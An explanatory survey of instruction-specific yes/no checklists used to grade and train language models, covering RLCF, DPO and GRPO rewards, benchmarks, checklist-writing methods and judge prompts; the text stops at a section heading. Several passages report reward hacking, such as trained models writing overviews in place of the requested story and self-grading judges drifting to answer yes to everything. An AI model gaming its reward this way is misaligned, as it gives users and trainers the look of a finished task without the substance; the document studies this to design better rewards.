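# Instruction-specific checklists as feedback for training and evaluating AI models

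## What an instruction-specific checklist is

An instruction-specific checklist is a list of yes/no questions for judging responses to one instruction. A language model usually writes the questions, and a person or a language model answers them for each response. Researchers use the answers to compare models, to train them, and to tell a model what to fix in a draft.

Take the instruction "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word travel." It gives three questions, or *items*:

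1. Does the response contain exactly three bullet points?
2. Is the response about Paris?
3. Does the response avoid the word "travel"?

Suppose a model replies with three bullets saying that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, the Seine runs through the middle of the city, and the Métro makes travel across it quick. The checklist answers for this response are yes, yes and no. Its *pass rate*, the share of items it satisfies, is 2/3. It does not achieve *strict success*, which requires satisfying every item. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example to introduce *partial credit*, which gives this response a training reward of 2/3 instead of zero.

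In symbols, let $y_k$ be 1 if the response satisfies item $k$ and 0 if it does not, with $K$ items in all. Then

$$\text{pass rate}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k,\qquad \text{strict success}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}y_k.$$

A single "no" makes the product zero but lowers the average by only $1/K$. On a ten-item checklist, a response that fails one item has a pass rate of 0.9 and a strict success of 0, so the choice between the two measures matters more as instructions get longer.

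### The definition

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), defines a checklist as a set of yes/no questions that a grader must answer about a particular response. The response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes.

The third part is demanding because a list can pass bad responses or fail good ones. The Paris list above is arguably too short, since it would pass three bullets claiming that Paris is the capital of Spain, which few people would accept. Adding an item on whether the response mentions the Eiffel Tower would make good responses fail. The RLCF paper therefore calls for lists that are comprehensive (they cover most of what matters) and natural (the instruction implies each item). It also calls for items that are objective and atomic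 (each covers one aspect of quality), because they are easier to grade.

Real checklists only approximate this. In early RLCF experiments, the trained models sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. To fix this, the researchers added the same "universal requirement" to the end of every list: the response should address the request directly, without off-topic material, and should suit the tone of the context. This item is not specific to any instruction, and it combines two requirements even though checklist items are supposed to be atomic.

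Checklist feedback uses three components. The *checklist generator* is the language model that writes the list. The *judge* is a language model that grades the response. A *checking program* is code that determines exactly whether the response satisfies an item. It suits the first and third Paris items because code can count bullets and search for a word, although somebody still has to decide whether "travelling" counts. The second item needs a judge. Some papers call the judge a verifier, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, discusses this sort of prompt-specific feedback under the heading of rubrics.

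### Fixed principles, reward models and single verdicts

Checklists compete with three older ways of grading a response.

One approach is to apply the same principles to every instruction. In UltraFeedback, a scheme that the RLCF paper uses for comparison, a judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the four ratings are averaged. The forbidden word in the Paris response affects the instruction-following rating but hardly changes the other three, so the average hides most of the failure. Writing the principles as yes/no questions does not fix this by itself. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that collects published checklist methods, distinguishes lists written for each input from lists shared across a dataset. A shared list can work well for grading the coherence of a hundred summaries, for example, but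 it cannot include an item about the word "travel" unless every instruction in the dataset bans that word.

A *reward model* has no written criteria at all. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe: human labellers see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and developers then train a copy of a language model on those choices until it can predict them. The finished model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Training fits the numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

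$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

A lead of one point means a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and a score of 25 has no meaning on its own. A pass rate of 2/3 on the Paris list, by contrast, means the response failed one item, and the answers show which one. The reward model's advantage is that it can pick up qualities people respond to but can't describe, while a checklist generator has to put everything into words. But the reward model also learns from labels on which people disagree, and Lambert and colleagues note that these disagreements limit accuracy to between 60 and 70% on some older preference datasets.

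The remaining alternative is the *single verdict*, where a judge reads the whole response and gives one overall score or one pass/fail decision. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, object that such scores are opaque and that graders struggle to agree when a response meets only part of an instruction. On their own five-point scale, a 4 is for a mostly accurate response with slight errors, and a 3 is for one that lacks critical details or includes inaccuracies. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether the one forbidden word in the Paris response is a slight error, but they could not disagree about item 3.

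The RLCF paper compares the methods on one example, an instruction to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response was a correct translation and the other was a string of fragments in several languages. A judge without a checklist gave both responses 100 out of 100. The same judge, grading item by item, gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. A reward model also ranked them correctly, with scores of 25.5 and 0.0. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often a single overall score is this wrong.

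### How grades become training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes a response to a prompt, and a grader gives the response a numerical score, the *reward*. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. This differs from instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The reward can come from a person, a reward model, a checking program or a checklist, and the optimizer will exploit any flaws in it. Lambert calls this over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off and then falls. Most methods therefore penalise the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, the *reference model*.

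Some methods train on *preference pairs* rather than numerical rewards. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the Paris instruction, a response that satisfies all three items could be chosen and the response with "travel" in it rejected. The labels can come from human labellers, a reward model or, in RLCF, the checklist scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, and adjust the policy directly. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to a response $y$, and $p_0(y)$ the probability that the reference model gives to it. The response's gain is $g(y)=\log\big(p(y)/p_0(y)\big)$, which rises as the response becomes more probable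 than it was when training began. DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one, and the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round pull hardest. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model.

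The DPO formula doesn't include the size of the gap between the two responses' pass rates, so a pair with pass rates of 1 and 2/3 enters it the same way as a pair with pass rates of 1 and 0. Apart from the order of the two responses, the information in a checklist can affect DPO only through the choice of which pairs to train on.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does use the size of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that needs a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the current policy, scores them all, and measures each against the rest of the group:

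$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive *advantage* $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. This is *online* training because the current model generates the responses. DPO is usually *offline* because its pairs exist before training starts.

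*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if the responses in a group all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Paris instruction, with pass rates of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If the reward is strict success, all four score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the pass rate, the mean is 1/2, the standard deviation is 1/6, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model then learns to write more responses like the first two, even though both break the instruction.

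### Six benchmarks

Most experiments with checklists report results on some of the following tests.

- **IFEval.** Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of requirement that a program can check, exact bullet counts and forbidden words among them.
- **InFoBench.** Qin and colleagues broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and report the share that a model's responses satisfy.
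- **FollowBench.** Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, add constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five, to find the point at which a model starts to drop them.
- **AlpacaEval.** A judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with a baseline model's and reports a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a version that corrects for the judge's bias towards long responses.
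- **Arena-Hard.** Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 difficult prompts from real users' conversations, again with a judge comparing each response to a baseline model's.
- **RewardBench.** This one tests graders. It counts how often a reward model gives the chosen response in a preference pair a higher score than the rejected one, so guessing earns 50%.

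The first three grade each requirement separately. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare whole responses, so a gain there suggests that a judge generally likes the model's responses more, which doesn't necessarily mean the model obeys constraints better. The correction for length also matters. Dubois and colleagues raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it to be detailed instead of concise. With the correction, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

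IFEval reports "strict" accuracy, which checks the response as written, and "loose" accuracy, which also checks it with markup or an opening or closing line removed. Strict success corresponds instead to IFEval's *prompt-level* accuracy, the share of prompts on which a model meets every requirement. Its *instruction-level* accuracy is the share of all requirements met. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level, both under the "strict" check.

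All six tests date from 2023 and 2024, and parts of them have become too easy for strong models. *Eureka* (2024) found that strong models scored close to 100% on some IFEval categories, though still under 80% on keyword and length requirements. Harder tests have since appeared. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists IFBench among the benchmarks with more varied constraints, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on its test than on the original RewardBench. The older tests are still useful for comparing training methods applied to the same small model, which is mostly how checklist research uses them.

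### From image prompts to self-grading

Early versions of the method evaluated images as well as text. In March 2023, *TIFA* turned 4,000 prompts for image generators into about 25,000 questions with known answers and had a question-answering model answer them from the generated images. Later that year, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge, yes or no, whether a response met each constraint in FollowBench's open-ended instructions.

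InFoBench, a text benchmark from January 2024, is based entirely on such questions. Subject experts wrote the questions for its harder half by hand, which limits how many instructions anyone can cover. TICK, published by Cook and colleagues the same year, removed that limit by prompting a language model to write the checklist directly from the instruction.

Once models could write the checklists, it was possible to produce enough of them for training. In 2025 RLCF produced checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations, ranked pairs of responses by their checklist scores, and used DPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on the pairs. It left online training for later work. In May 2026 Dash and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, trained a model online using GRPO, with the checklist pass rate as the reward. They also had the model grade its own responses during training,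 and found that without safeguards it drifts towards answering yes to every item.

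## How a checklist is written from an instruction

Almost the whole checklist for the Paris instruction can be written by turning each of its demands into a question. Most instructions specify less. One user in RLCF's training data asked how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, and specified almost nothing about what separates a good answer from a bad one. Methods for writing checklists differ mainly in what the checklist generator receives besides the instruction, which can be nothing, some sample responses or a correct answer.

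### Direct generation

In direct generation, the generator sees only the instruction. Dash and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write lists for their training instructions in advance, and kept the lists fixed throughout training. Their prompt gives the generator these directions:

- Write an exhaustive list of yes/no questions for judging whether a response is completely correct, and consider edge cases.
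- The answer to each question should be yes if and only if the response is correct.
- Leave out anything inessential, even if a "yes" would point to a better response.
- Put the most important questions first.
- Return a numbered list and nothing else.

Most of the resulting lists have between five and eight items, and a few are much longer.

The "if and only if" condition can only hold for the checklist as a whole, not for a single item. For example, a response with three bullet points about Madrid satisfies the item on bullet points but is still wrong. The order of the items doesn't affect the reward, because the pass rate counts every item equally. The difficult part is making the list exhaustive while leaving out inessential items. A generator can add requirements nobody asked for if it puts too much weight on completeness, or omit necessary ones if it puts too much on brevity.

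Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the checklists short in *XIFBench*, a test of instruction following in six languages, by telling GPT-4o to list only requirements that come directly from the instruction. Two annotators then checked the lists for 60 instructions. Of the items, 99.8% were explicit in the instruction and 95.9% covered a single aspect. 56 of the 60 lists (93.3%) covered every stated constraint. But because the annotators counted only stated constraints, a one-item list for the dyspraxia question would also be complete by their standard.

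TICK, the 2024 protocol that removed the need for hand-written lists, is also a direct method. In Zhou and Tan's library AutoChecklist, the TICK pipeline takes the instruction without a reference answer and scores a response by the share of checklist items it passes. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reused the TICK prompt, which limits the checklist to two to eight items and includes several worked examples, but had to omit the examples because the TICK paper doesn't specify them.

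The study compared this prompt with five others, all using GPT-4o as the generator. One was a plain baseline. Another asked for half as many items as the baseline, and a third asked for one and a half times as many. The fourth had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its own list, and the fifth told it to consider possible answers while writing the items. Eight judges then used the lists to compare 885 pairs of responses and to score 250 single responses. No prompt was best for every judge and task.

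The prompts produced different kinds of items. For the derivative of $2x^2+5x$, the baseline list checked whether the response applied the power rule correctly, while the answer-aware list checked whether it arrived at $4x+5$. The second item is much easier to grade, since the judge doesn't have to do any calculus. It is also riskier, because if the generator gets the derivative wrong, every correct response fails that item.

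Generated checklists overlap substantially with human-written ones. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 158 items generated by GPT-4o with 116 that people had written for the same InFoBench instructions, and more than half of the items had a counterpart in the other set. The items only GPT-4o wrote often covered things that the instruction didn't state but that mattered for a good response. Those only people wrote were mostly about output format.

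### Candidate-based generation

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* raises the concern that a checklist generated directly from an instruction may just repeat the instruction in pieces. It instead defines a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes a response fail. Its method looks for these aspects by examining responses, including some bad ones.

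1. **Sample responses.** Four small Qwen2.5 models, with between half a billion and seven billion parameters, each answer the instruction. The range of sizes gives a range of quality.
2. **List the failures.** A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the responses and writes a checklist covering all the ways a response could fail.
3. **Weight the items.** The same model gives each item an importance from 0 to 100, which RLCF later uses to average the item scores.

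For the Paris instruction, the smallest model might write a paragraph instead of bullet points. Another might write three good bullets under the heading "Three travel tips". A generator shown this heading can write a more specific item, such as "Does the whole response, including any title or introduction, avoid the word 'travel'?" Given only the instruction, it is less likely to write an item that covers titles.

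RLCF's lists show what this adds. The instruction to make a sentence with "dense" got two items: whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (75). The dyspraxia question got five:

- Does the text explain how dyspraxia affects incident command? (100)
- Does it have a logical flow? (90)
- Does it cover multiple ways that dyspraxia has an impact? (80)
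- Is it free of irrelevant information? (75)
- Is it concise? (75)

Only the first of these is in the question. The others are sensible guesses about what the user wanted, but a fire officer preparing a training course might have preferred a long answer to a concise one.

A checklist written from sampled responses covers the failures of the models that produced them, but the model in training may fail differently, especially once it has improved. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes a way to extend the list later. The generator reads two responses and notes their concrete failures. It can then add an item about the quality behind a failure, but only if no existing item gives the two responses different answers. This test makes sense for online training because an item that every response in a group passes has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

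### Generation from a reference answer

When a question has a right answer, the generator can be given that answer along with the question. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from sources including the California bar exam, Korean university essay tests and collections of hard math problems. Some institutions had published marking criteria, but most had published only reference answers. For problems with only a reference answer, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote checklists from the problem and that answer, and the researchers revised them by hand. The final checklists have 9.9 items on average and at most 23.

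The reference answer lets a generator write items about facts and reasoning that it might not have worked out correctly by itself. But the generator may also copy accidental features of the answer into the checklist. If the reference response to the Paris instruction mentions the Eiffel Tower, for example, the generator could easily make the mistake of writing an item about it. *Rubricon* (2026) guards against this mistake in mathematics by requiring items to credit any valid route to the right answer, not just one particular derivation.

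*ARES* (2026) generates the question, the reference answer and the checklist items together from one source document. Harder questions get more items, with separate checks for exceptions and common errors. Some items have negative weights, so a response loses reward for serious mistakes.

Developers can also combine these sources. For both RLCF methods, AutoChecklist includes versions that take a reference response. It also includes another version that uses only sampled candidates.

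### Lists for one instruction and lists for a whole dataset

Zhou and Tan sort published methods into five types:

| Type | Scope | Where the items come from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One instruction | The instruction, sometimes with a reference answer |
| Contrastive | One instruction | Differences between good and bad responses, as in candidate-based generation |
| Inductive | Whole dataset | Users' feedback or reviews, generalised into questions |
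| Deductive | Whole dataset | Qualities that experts define in advance, such as fluency, broken into questions |
| Interactive | Whole dataset | Comments that people and models make while thinking aloud as they evaluate |

*From Feedback to Checklists* (2025), an example of the inductive type, turns user feedback on AI-written clinical notes into 25 questions for grading any such note. The questions covered nearly all of the feedback (a coverage score of 0.988). Shared lists like this need more cleaning than lists for one instruction, because a thousand comments contain many duplicates and many complaints that apply to only one case. AutoChecklist has tools for merging similar questions, removing overly specific ones, testing whether a language model can apply a question reliably, and choosing a short subset.

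A shared list can capture patterns that no single input reveals. Zhou and Tan tested shared lists and lists written for each input on 100 pairs of a peer review and the author's reply, from a 2019 machine learning conference. Lists written for each review were best at separating accepted papers from rejected ones, but only the shared lists significantly predicted whether the reviewer would change the rating. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the shared lists scored 0.668 (deductive) and 0.630 (inductive), while the lists written for each review scored 0.587 (direct) and 0.531 (contrastive). This may be because similar things persuade reviewers from paper to paper. User instructions vary far more, which is why most of the training research uses a separate list for each.

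### Four qualities and four faults

The RLCF paper rates checklists on the four qualities that its definition calls for: naturalness, comprehensiveness, objectivity and atomicity. An objective item has an answer that careful graders would agree on, ideally one that a program could determine.

Dash and colleagues name four common faults, each of which breaks at least one of these standards. The faults are easiest to see when scoring the response from the previous section, which has three bullets about Paris, one of which contains the word "travel". That response scores 2/3 on the correct three-item checklist.

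A merged item checks two requirements at once, as in Dash and colleagues' example, "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" With the "travel" item, this makes a two-item list, and the response scores 1/2. The merged item also hides differences between failures. Four bullets about Paris and four about Lyon get the same score, although only the first response is on the right subject. Judges also handle merged items badly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an error in which the judge accepts one condition and skips the other. It is easy to merge requirements by accident. GPT-4o did so when generating constraints for XIFBench, producing "Maintain a neutral but informative tone", which Li and colleagues point out is two requirements.

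**Over-split items.** Suppose the generator writes eight items. Three check that a first, second and third bullet exist, one checks that there is no fourth, three check that the first, second and third bullets are each about Paris, and one checks that the response avoids "travel". The response now scores 7/8. The forbidden word lowers the reward by an eighth instead of a third, only because the generator wrote more items about bullets. Splitting also counts some failures twice. A response with only two bullets fails both the item that checks for a third bullet and the item that checks whether the third is about Paris.

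Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, propose "maximum viable atomicity", meaning that each checklist item should test the smallest *meaningful* unit. They argue that splitting too literally can steer training towards responses that are confidently wrong but superficially similar to correct ones.

Dash and colleagues give "Is the response engaging?" as an example of an invented item, one that the instruction doesn't ask for. If it is added to the three correct items, a plain response that follows the whole instruction scores 3/4. A lively response that breaks the instruction by using the word "travel" also scores 3/4, so the reward no longer favours the response that did what the user asked. The item is also subjective, so a quarter of the score depends on the judge's taste.

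A generated checklist can miss items. If the generator omits the "travel" item, the response scores 2 out of 2, and nothing in the reward discourages the word. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two real cases where a poor response earned full reward from a directly generated list. One list lacked a factual check, and the other left a definition vague.

Under strict success, a missing item can only increase the number of responses that pass, while an invented item can only reduce it. RLCF's researchers cite evidence that wrongly rewarding a bad response often does more harm in reinforcement learning than wrongly rejecting a good one, so missing items are the more worrying fault. Padding the list is still risky, because under partial credit an invented item can help a bad response catch up with a good one, as the "engaging" item shows.

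### Catching bad items

Lee and colleagues filtered RefineBench's checklist items by having GPT-4.1 grade each reference answer against the checklist for its problem, then dropping any item the answer failed. They removed only 1.1% of the items, which they take as a sign of good quality. This is weak evidence, because the models that wrote the items were given those same answers. The filter can catch items that are wrong or too strict, but it can't detect missing items or items so easy that bad responses also pass them.

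The human check is more convincing. Experts with PhDs judged 821 of 854 items (96.1%), drawn from 100 problems, appropriate for evaluating a response. They approved all 95 chemistry items and rejected only one each in mathematics and the humanities. Engineering had the lowest approval rate, with 82 of 92. The sample had no law problems, although law makes up 14% of the benchmark. The experts also judged only the items they were shown, so neither check measures comprehensiveness.

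*Rubricon* has rules for filling gaps in a checklist. The generator looks for something important that a response could leave out without penalty under the current list. It adds an item only if the omission is concrete and relevant, splits it if it contains several independent requirements, and skips anything vague or purely stylistic. Under these rules, the generator would skip "Is the response engaging?" but would add a check for a word the instruction bans if the list had missed it.

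Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, have human experts write the items and test each one against the judge. The expert grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge's grade matches. Then the expert edits the response so that the correct answer to the item changes, and checks that the judge's answer changes too. This catches items that are too easy to pass, which RefineBench's filter would miss, and reveals ambiguities that are hard to foresee. For a poem that was supposed to avoid alliteration, the judge flagged the words "his heart". The expert fixed the item by specifying poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

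The experts also read several model responses before writing anything and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish-language economics article. Items based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Reading responses first is much like candidate-based generation, except that people do it. This is expensive, and their training set has 1,000 instructions, with a median of 19 items per instruction, while RLCF's has 130,000 instructions.

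### The universal item

Some gaps in a checklist show up only when a model trains against it. The high-level overviews in RLCF's early experiments exposed a gap of this kind. Suppose a user asks for a detective story with a twist, set in Lisbon. An overview explaining that the story follows a Lisbon detective who turns out to be the thief could plausibly pass the items on the setting, the detective and the twist. Those items are valid, but the list has no item checking that the response is a story. Generators rarely include one because ordinary responses seldom fail that way, but a model rewarded for covering the listed content can learn to write an overview instead of a story.

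The RLCF paper treats the overviews as a likely case of reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the reward. Its fix, the universal item about directness and tone, has the maximum weight of 100. This item makes up 36% of the total weight on the two-item "dense" list and 19% on the five-item dyspraxia list, so it matters most when the instruction gives the generator few requirements to list. Sun and colleagues had a similar problem earlier, in 2023, with a reward model that takes written instructions, and added three hand-picked instructions in every case.

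The universal item partly brings back the fixed principles that checklists were supposed to replace. That seems reasonable, since some requirements apply to every response and a generator can't be relied on to restate them 130,000 times. But the paper gives no benchmark scores for training without the item, so it is hard to tell how much of RLCF's success depends on it.

### Direct and candidate-based lists compared

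The RLCF researchers compared their two methods by generating both kinds of list for InFoBench's instructions. They rated the lists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated the lists for all 500.

| Quality | By hand: candidate-based | By hand: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
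| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Objectivity | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Atomicity | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

In both sets of ratings, the candidate-based lists score higher overall, but the direct lists score slightly higher on naturalness, probably because they stay closer to the instruction.

The human raters scored candidate-based lists eight points higher on comprehensiveness, while GPT-4o scored them more than four points lower. The paper describes the trends as consistent in direction, but this one isn't. The two evaluations used different instructions, and the difference in difficulty may explain the reversal. Or GPT-4o may have checked mainly whether a list repeated everything in the instruction, which is what direct generation does best. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, so the claim that sample responses help a generator find missing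 requirements is supported only by results on 50 easy instructions.

The atomicity scores are also odd, because the human raters gave direct lists 68.0 and GPT-4o gave them 98.6. Easy instructions should produce fewer merged items, so GPT-4o most likely overlooked merged items that people noticed. If so, its near-perfect scores for both methods are weak evidence that either one produces atomic items.

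Zhou and Tan's library provides a separate test with newer models. GPT-5-mini wrote checklists for 100 preference pairs from RewardBench, and GPT-5 graded both responses in each pair. With TICK's direct method, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs. With RLCF's method, using candidates and no reference answer, it scored higher in 70. The five-pair difference is too small to mean much, and only RLCF's pipeline weights the checklist items when combining them. Still, these results don't suggest that candidate-based checklists are better for picking the preferred response.

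### How much the lists matter in training

Training results provide the stronger argument for candidate-based lists. RLCF's researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with each kind of list. On FollowBench, the hard satisfaction rate, which measures strict success, rose from 71.4 to 72.8 with direct lists and to 75.3 with candidate-based ones. On IFEval, the strict prompt-level score fell from 72.5 to 69.5 with direct lists and barely changed, at 72.6, with candidate-based ones. On InFoBench, both kinds raised the score by about six points, to 84.3 with direct lists and 84.1 with candidate-based ones.

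The paper calls candidate-based lists "crucial" to making RLCF work. The results support this on IFEval and FollowBench but not on InFoBench. The researchers suggest that candidate-based lists are more detailed and objective, or that they give the model new information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, so it has less to learn from a list that only restates the instruction. The researchers also mention moderate variance on IFEval between their trained models, so the smaller differences there could be noise.

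Dash and colleagues separated the effect of the checklist from the effect of the judge. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, with lists from three sources. The weakest lists came from Command R7B itself, as it was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 wrote better ones. The third set consisted of the true constraints, which the training data records for every instruction. Two judges graded the responses, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. The model started at 73.89 on IFEval, and these are its scores after 200 training steps:

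| Source of the checklists | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| True constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

With the 20B judge, the model's own checklists produced a gain of barely one point, and switching to DeepSeek R1's checklists added seven more. With the 120B judge, the same switch added only three, so a stronger judge partly makes up for a weaker checklist. It may infer the intended meaning of badly worded items.

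Dash and colleagues also trained the model with checking programs in place of both the lists and the judge, and it scored 87.20. With DeepSeek R1's lists and the 20B judge, the model scored 4.8 points lower. Replacing the lists with the true constraints recovered 3.5 of those points, which leaves 1.3 for the judge's mistakes. With the 120B judge, the same replacement recovered 2.6 of 3.2 points. In this experiment, once a strong model wrote the lists and the judge was reasonably good, most of the remaining loss came from the lists.

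The setting exaggerates the value of the true constraints, though. Every training instruction used requirement types from IFEval, and IFEval tests nothing else. A generated list may include an item on whether two books are really science fiction. A user would care about this, but IFEval doesn't test it. The true constraints contain no such items, so all of the reward goes towards what the test measures. Ordinary requests like the dyspraxia question have no recorded set of true constraints to compare a generated list with.

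## How items are graded and combined into a score

The correct answer to the third Paris item, "Does the response avoid the word 'travel'?", is plainly no for the example response, but grading methods turn that "no" into quite different scores.

### What the judge sees

Dash and colleagues give the judge the instruction, the response and one checklist question, and ask it to answer only "yes" or "no". They never show the judge the other items.

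This leaves the judge to decide how strict to be. InFoBench's prompt, which *TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) reuses, sets the standard in advance by telling the judge to answer YES only if the text entirely fulfils the condition, and NO if there is even a minor inaccuracy. For example, if the question is whether every sentence uses the second person, one sentence that doesn't means NO. The answer is also NO if the question is about the second sentence and the response has only one. By these rules, one use of "travel" in three bullets fails the item.

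RLCF's judge gives a number from 0 to 100 instead. Its prompt describes five points on the scale: 100 is an optimal solution, 75 leaves room for minor improvements, 50 is adequate with notable flaws, 25 shows awareness of the requirement but handles it badly, and 0 is a failure or a critical error. The prompt's examples all respond to a request for a meat substitute and an explanation that is both factual and funny. A factual answer that isn't funny still gets 100 on the item about factual detail, because the judge should ignore qualities the item doesn't cover. But the prompt also tells the judge to start by checking whether the response is on topic and suits the context, which nearly repeats RLCF's universal item. A rambling response could therefore lose points on every item and again on the universal one.

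A numerical scale works well for an item like "Is the text concise?", where responses differ by degree. It works less well for the "travel" item. One judge could reasonably give 0 because the response breaks the rule, and another could give 25 because two of the three bullets follow it.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a scale between these two. Each item scores 1 if met, 0.5 if partially met and 0 if not. The judge must also copy one line from the response as evidence and give a short reason. For the "travel" item, that line would be the offending bullet, so a person could check the grade quickly.

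### One call per item or one for the whole list

A developer can send the judge each item in a separate call or the whole list at once. Zhou and Tan's library supports both. Sending the whole list is cheaper, but the judge's earlier answers may influence its later ones.

Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, tested whether the earlier checklist answers influenced later ones in open models of various sizes. They presented each checklist as a conversation and filled in the earlier answers themselves, first with all "yes" and then with all "no". The further down the list an item was, the more often the judge's answer differed between the two versions. Smaller models tended to be less consistent. RocketEval therefore grades each item in a separate call. To save money, it uses *prefix caching*, which processes the shared text, such as the instruction and response, once and reuses the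 result. The researchers estimate that grading a 1,024-question benchmark 1,000 times this way would cost \$71 with an eight-billion-parameter judge, compared with \$3,400 for GPT-4o writing an analysis and a single score for each response.

However, filling in the earlier answers regardless of the truth is an artificial test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two approaches in ordinary grading. Three inexpensive judges applied 5,003 criteria to 1,021 essays, dialogues and other texts. Separate calls meant about five times as many requests, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They cost 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although a change of hosting providers between the runs makes that comparison less reliable.

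The three judges were slightly more accurate with the whole list, by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The gains for Luna and Gemini came from a single set of essays by English learners. Without those essays, no judge was significantly more accurate either way.

The individual grades were less stable than the accuracy figures suggest. Grading the whole list in one call instead of using separate calls changed 24.3% of Luna's grades, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Some of this was randomness, since repeating an identical whole-list request for a sample of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of grades, respectively. Most of the criteria had several levels, but on the two datasets with yes/no answers, switching to one call changed between 3% and 14% of grades. One call per list is probably good enough for comparing models across hundreds of responses with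 a current judge, but a single item's grade may depend partly on how the request is made.

Some whole-list prompts also leave the final score to the judge. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), the judge answers every item and then chooses an overall score from 1 to 5. A 5 means the response meets all the criteria, a 4 most of them and a 3 some of them. A response that meets two of the three items on the Paris list could get a 4 or a 3, so this method brings back some of the vagueness of a single verdict.

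### Repeated sampling

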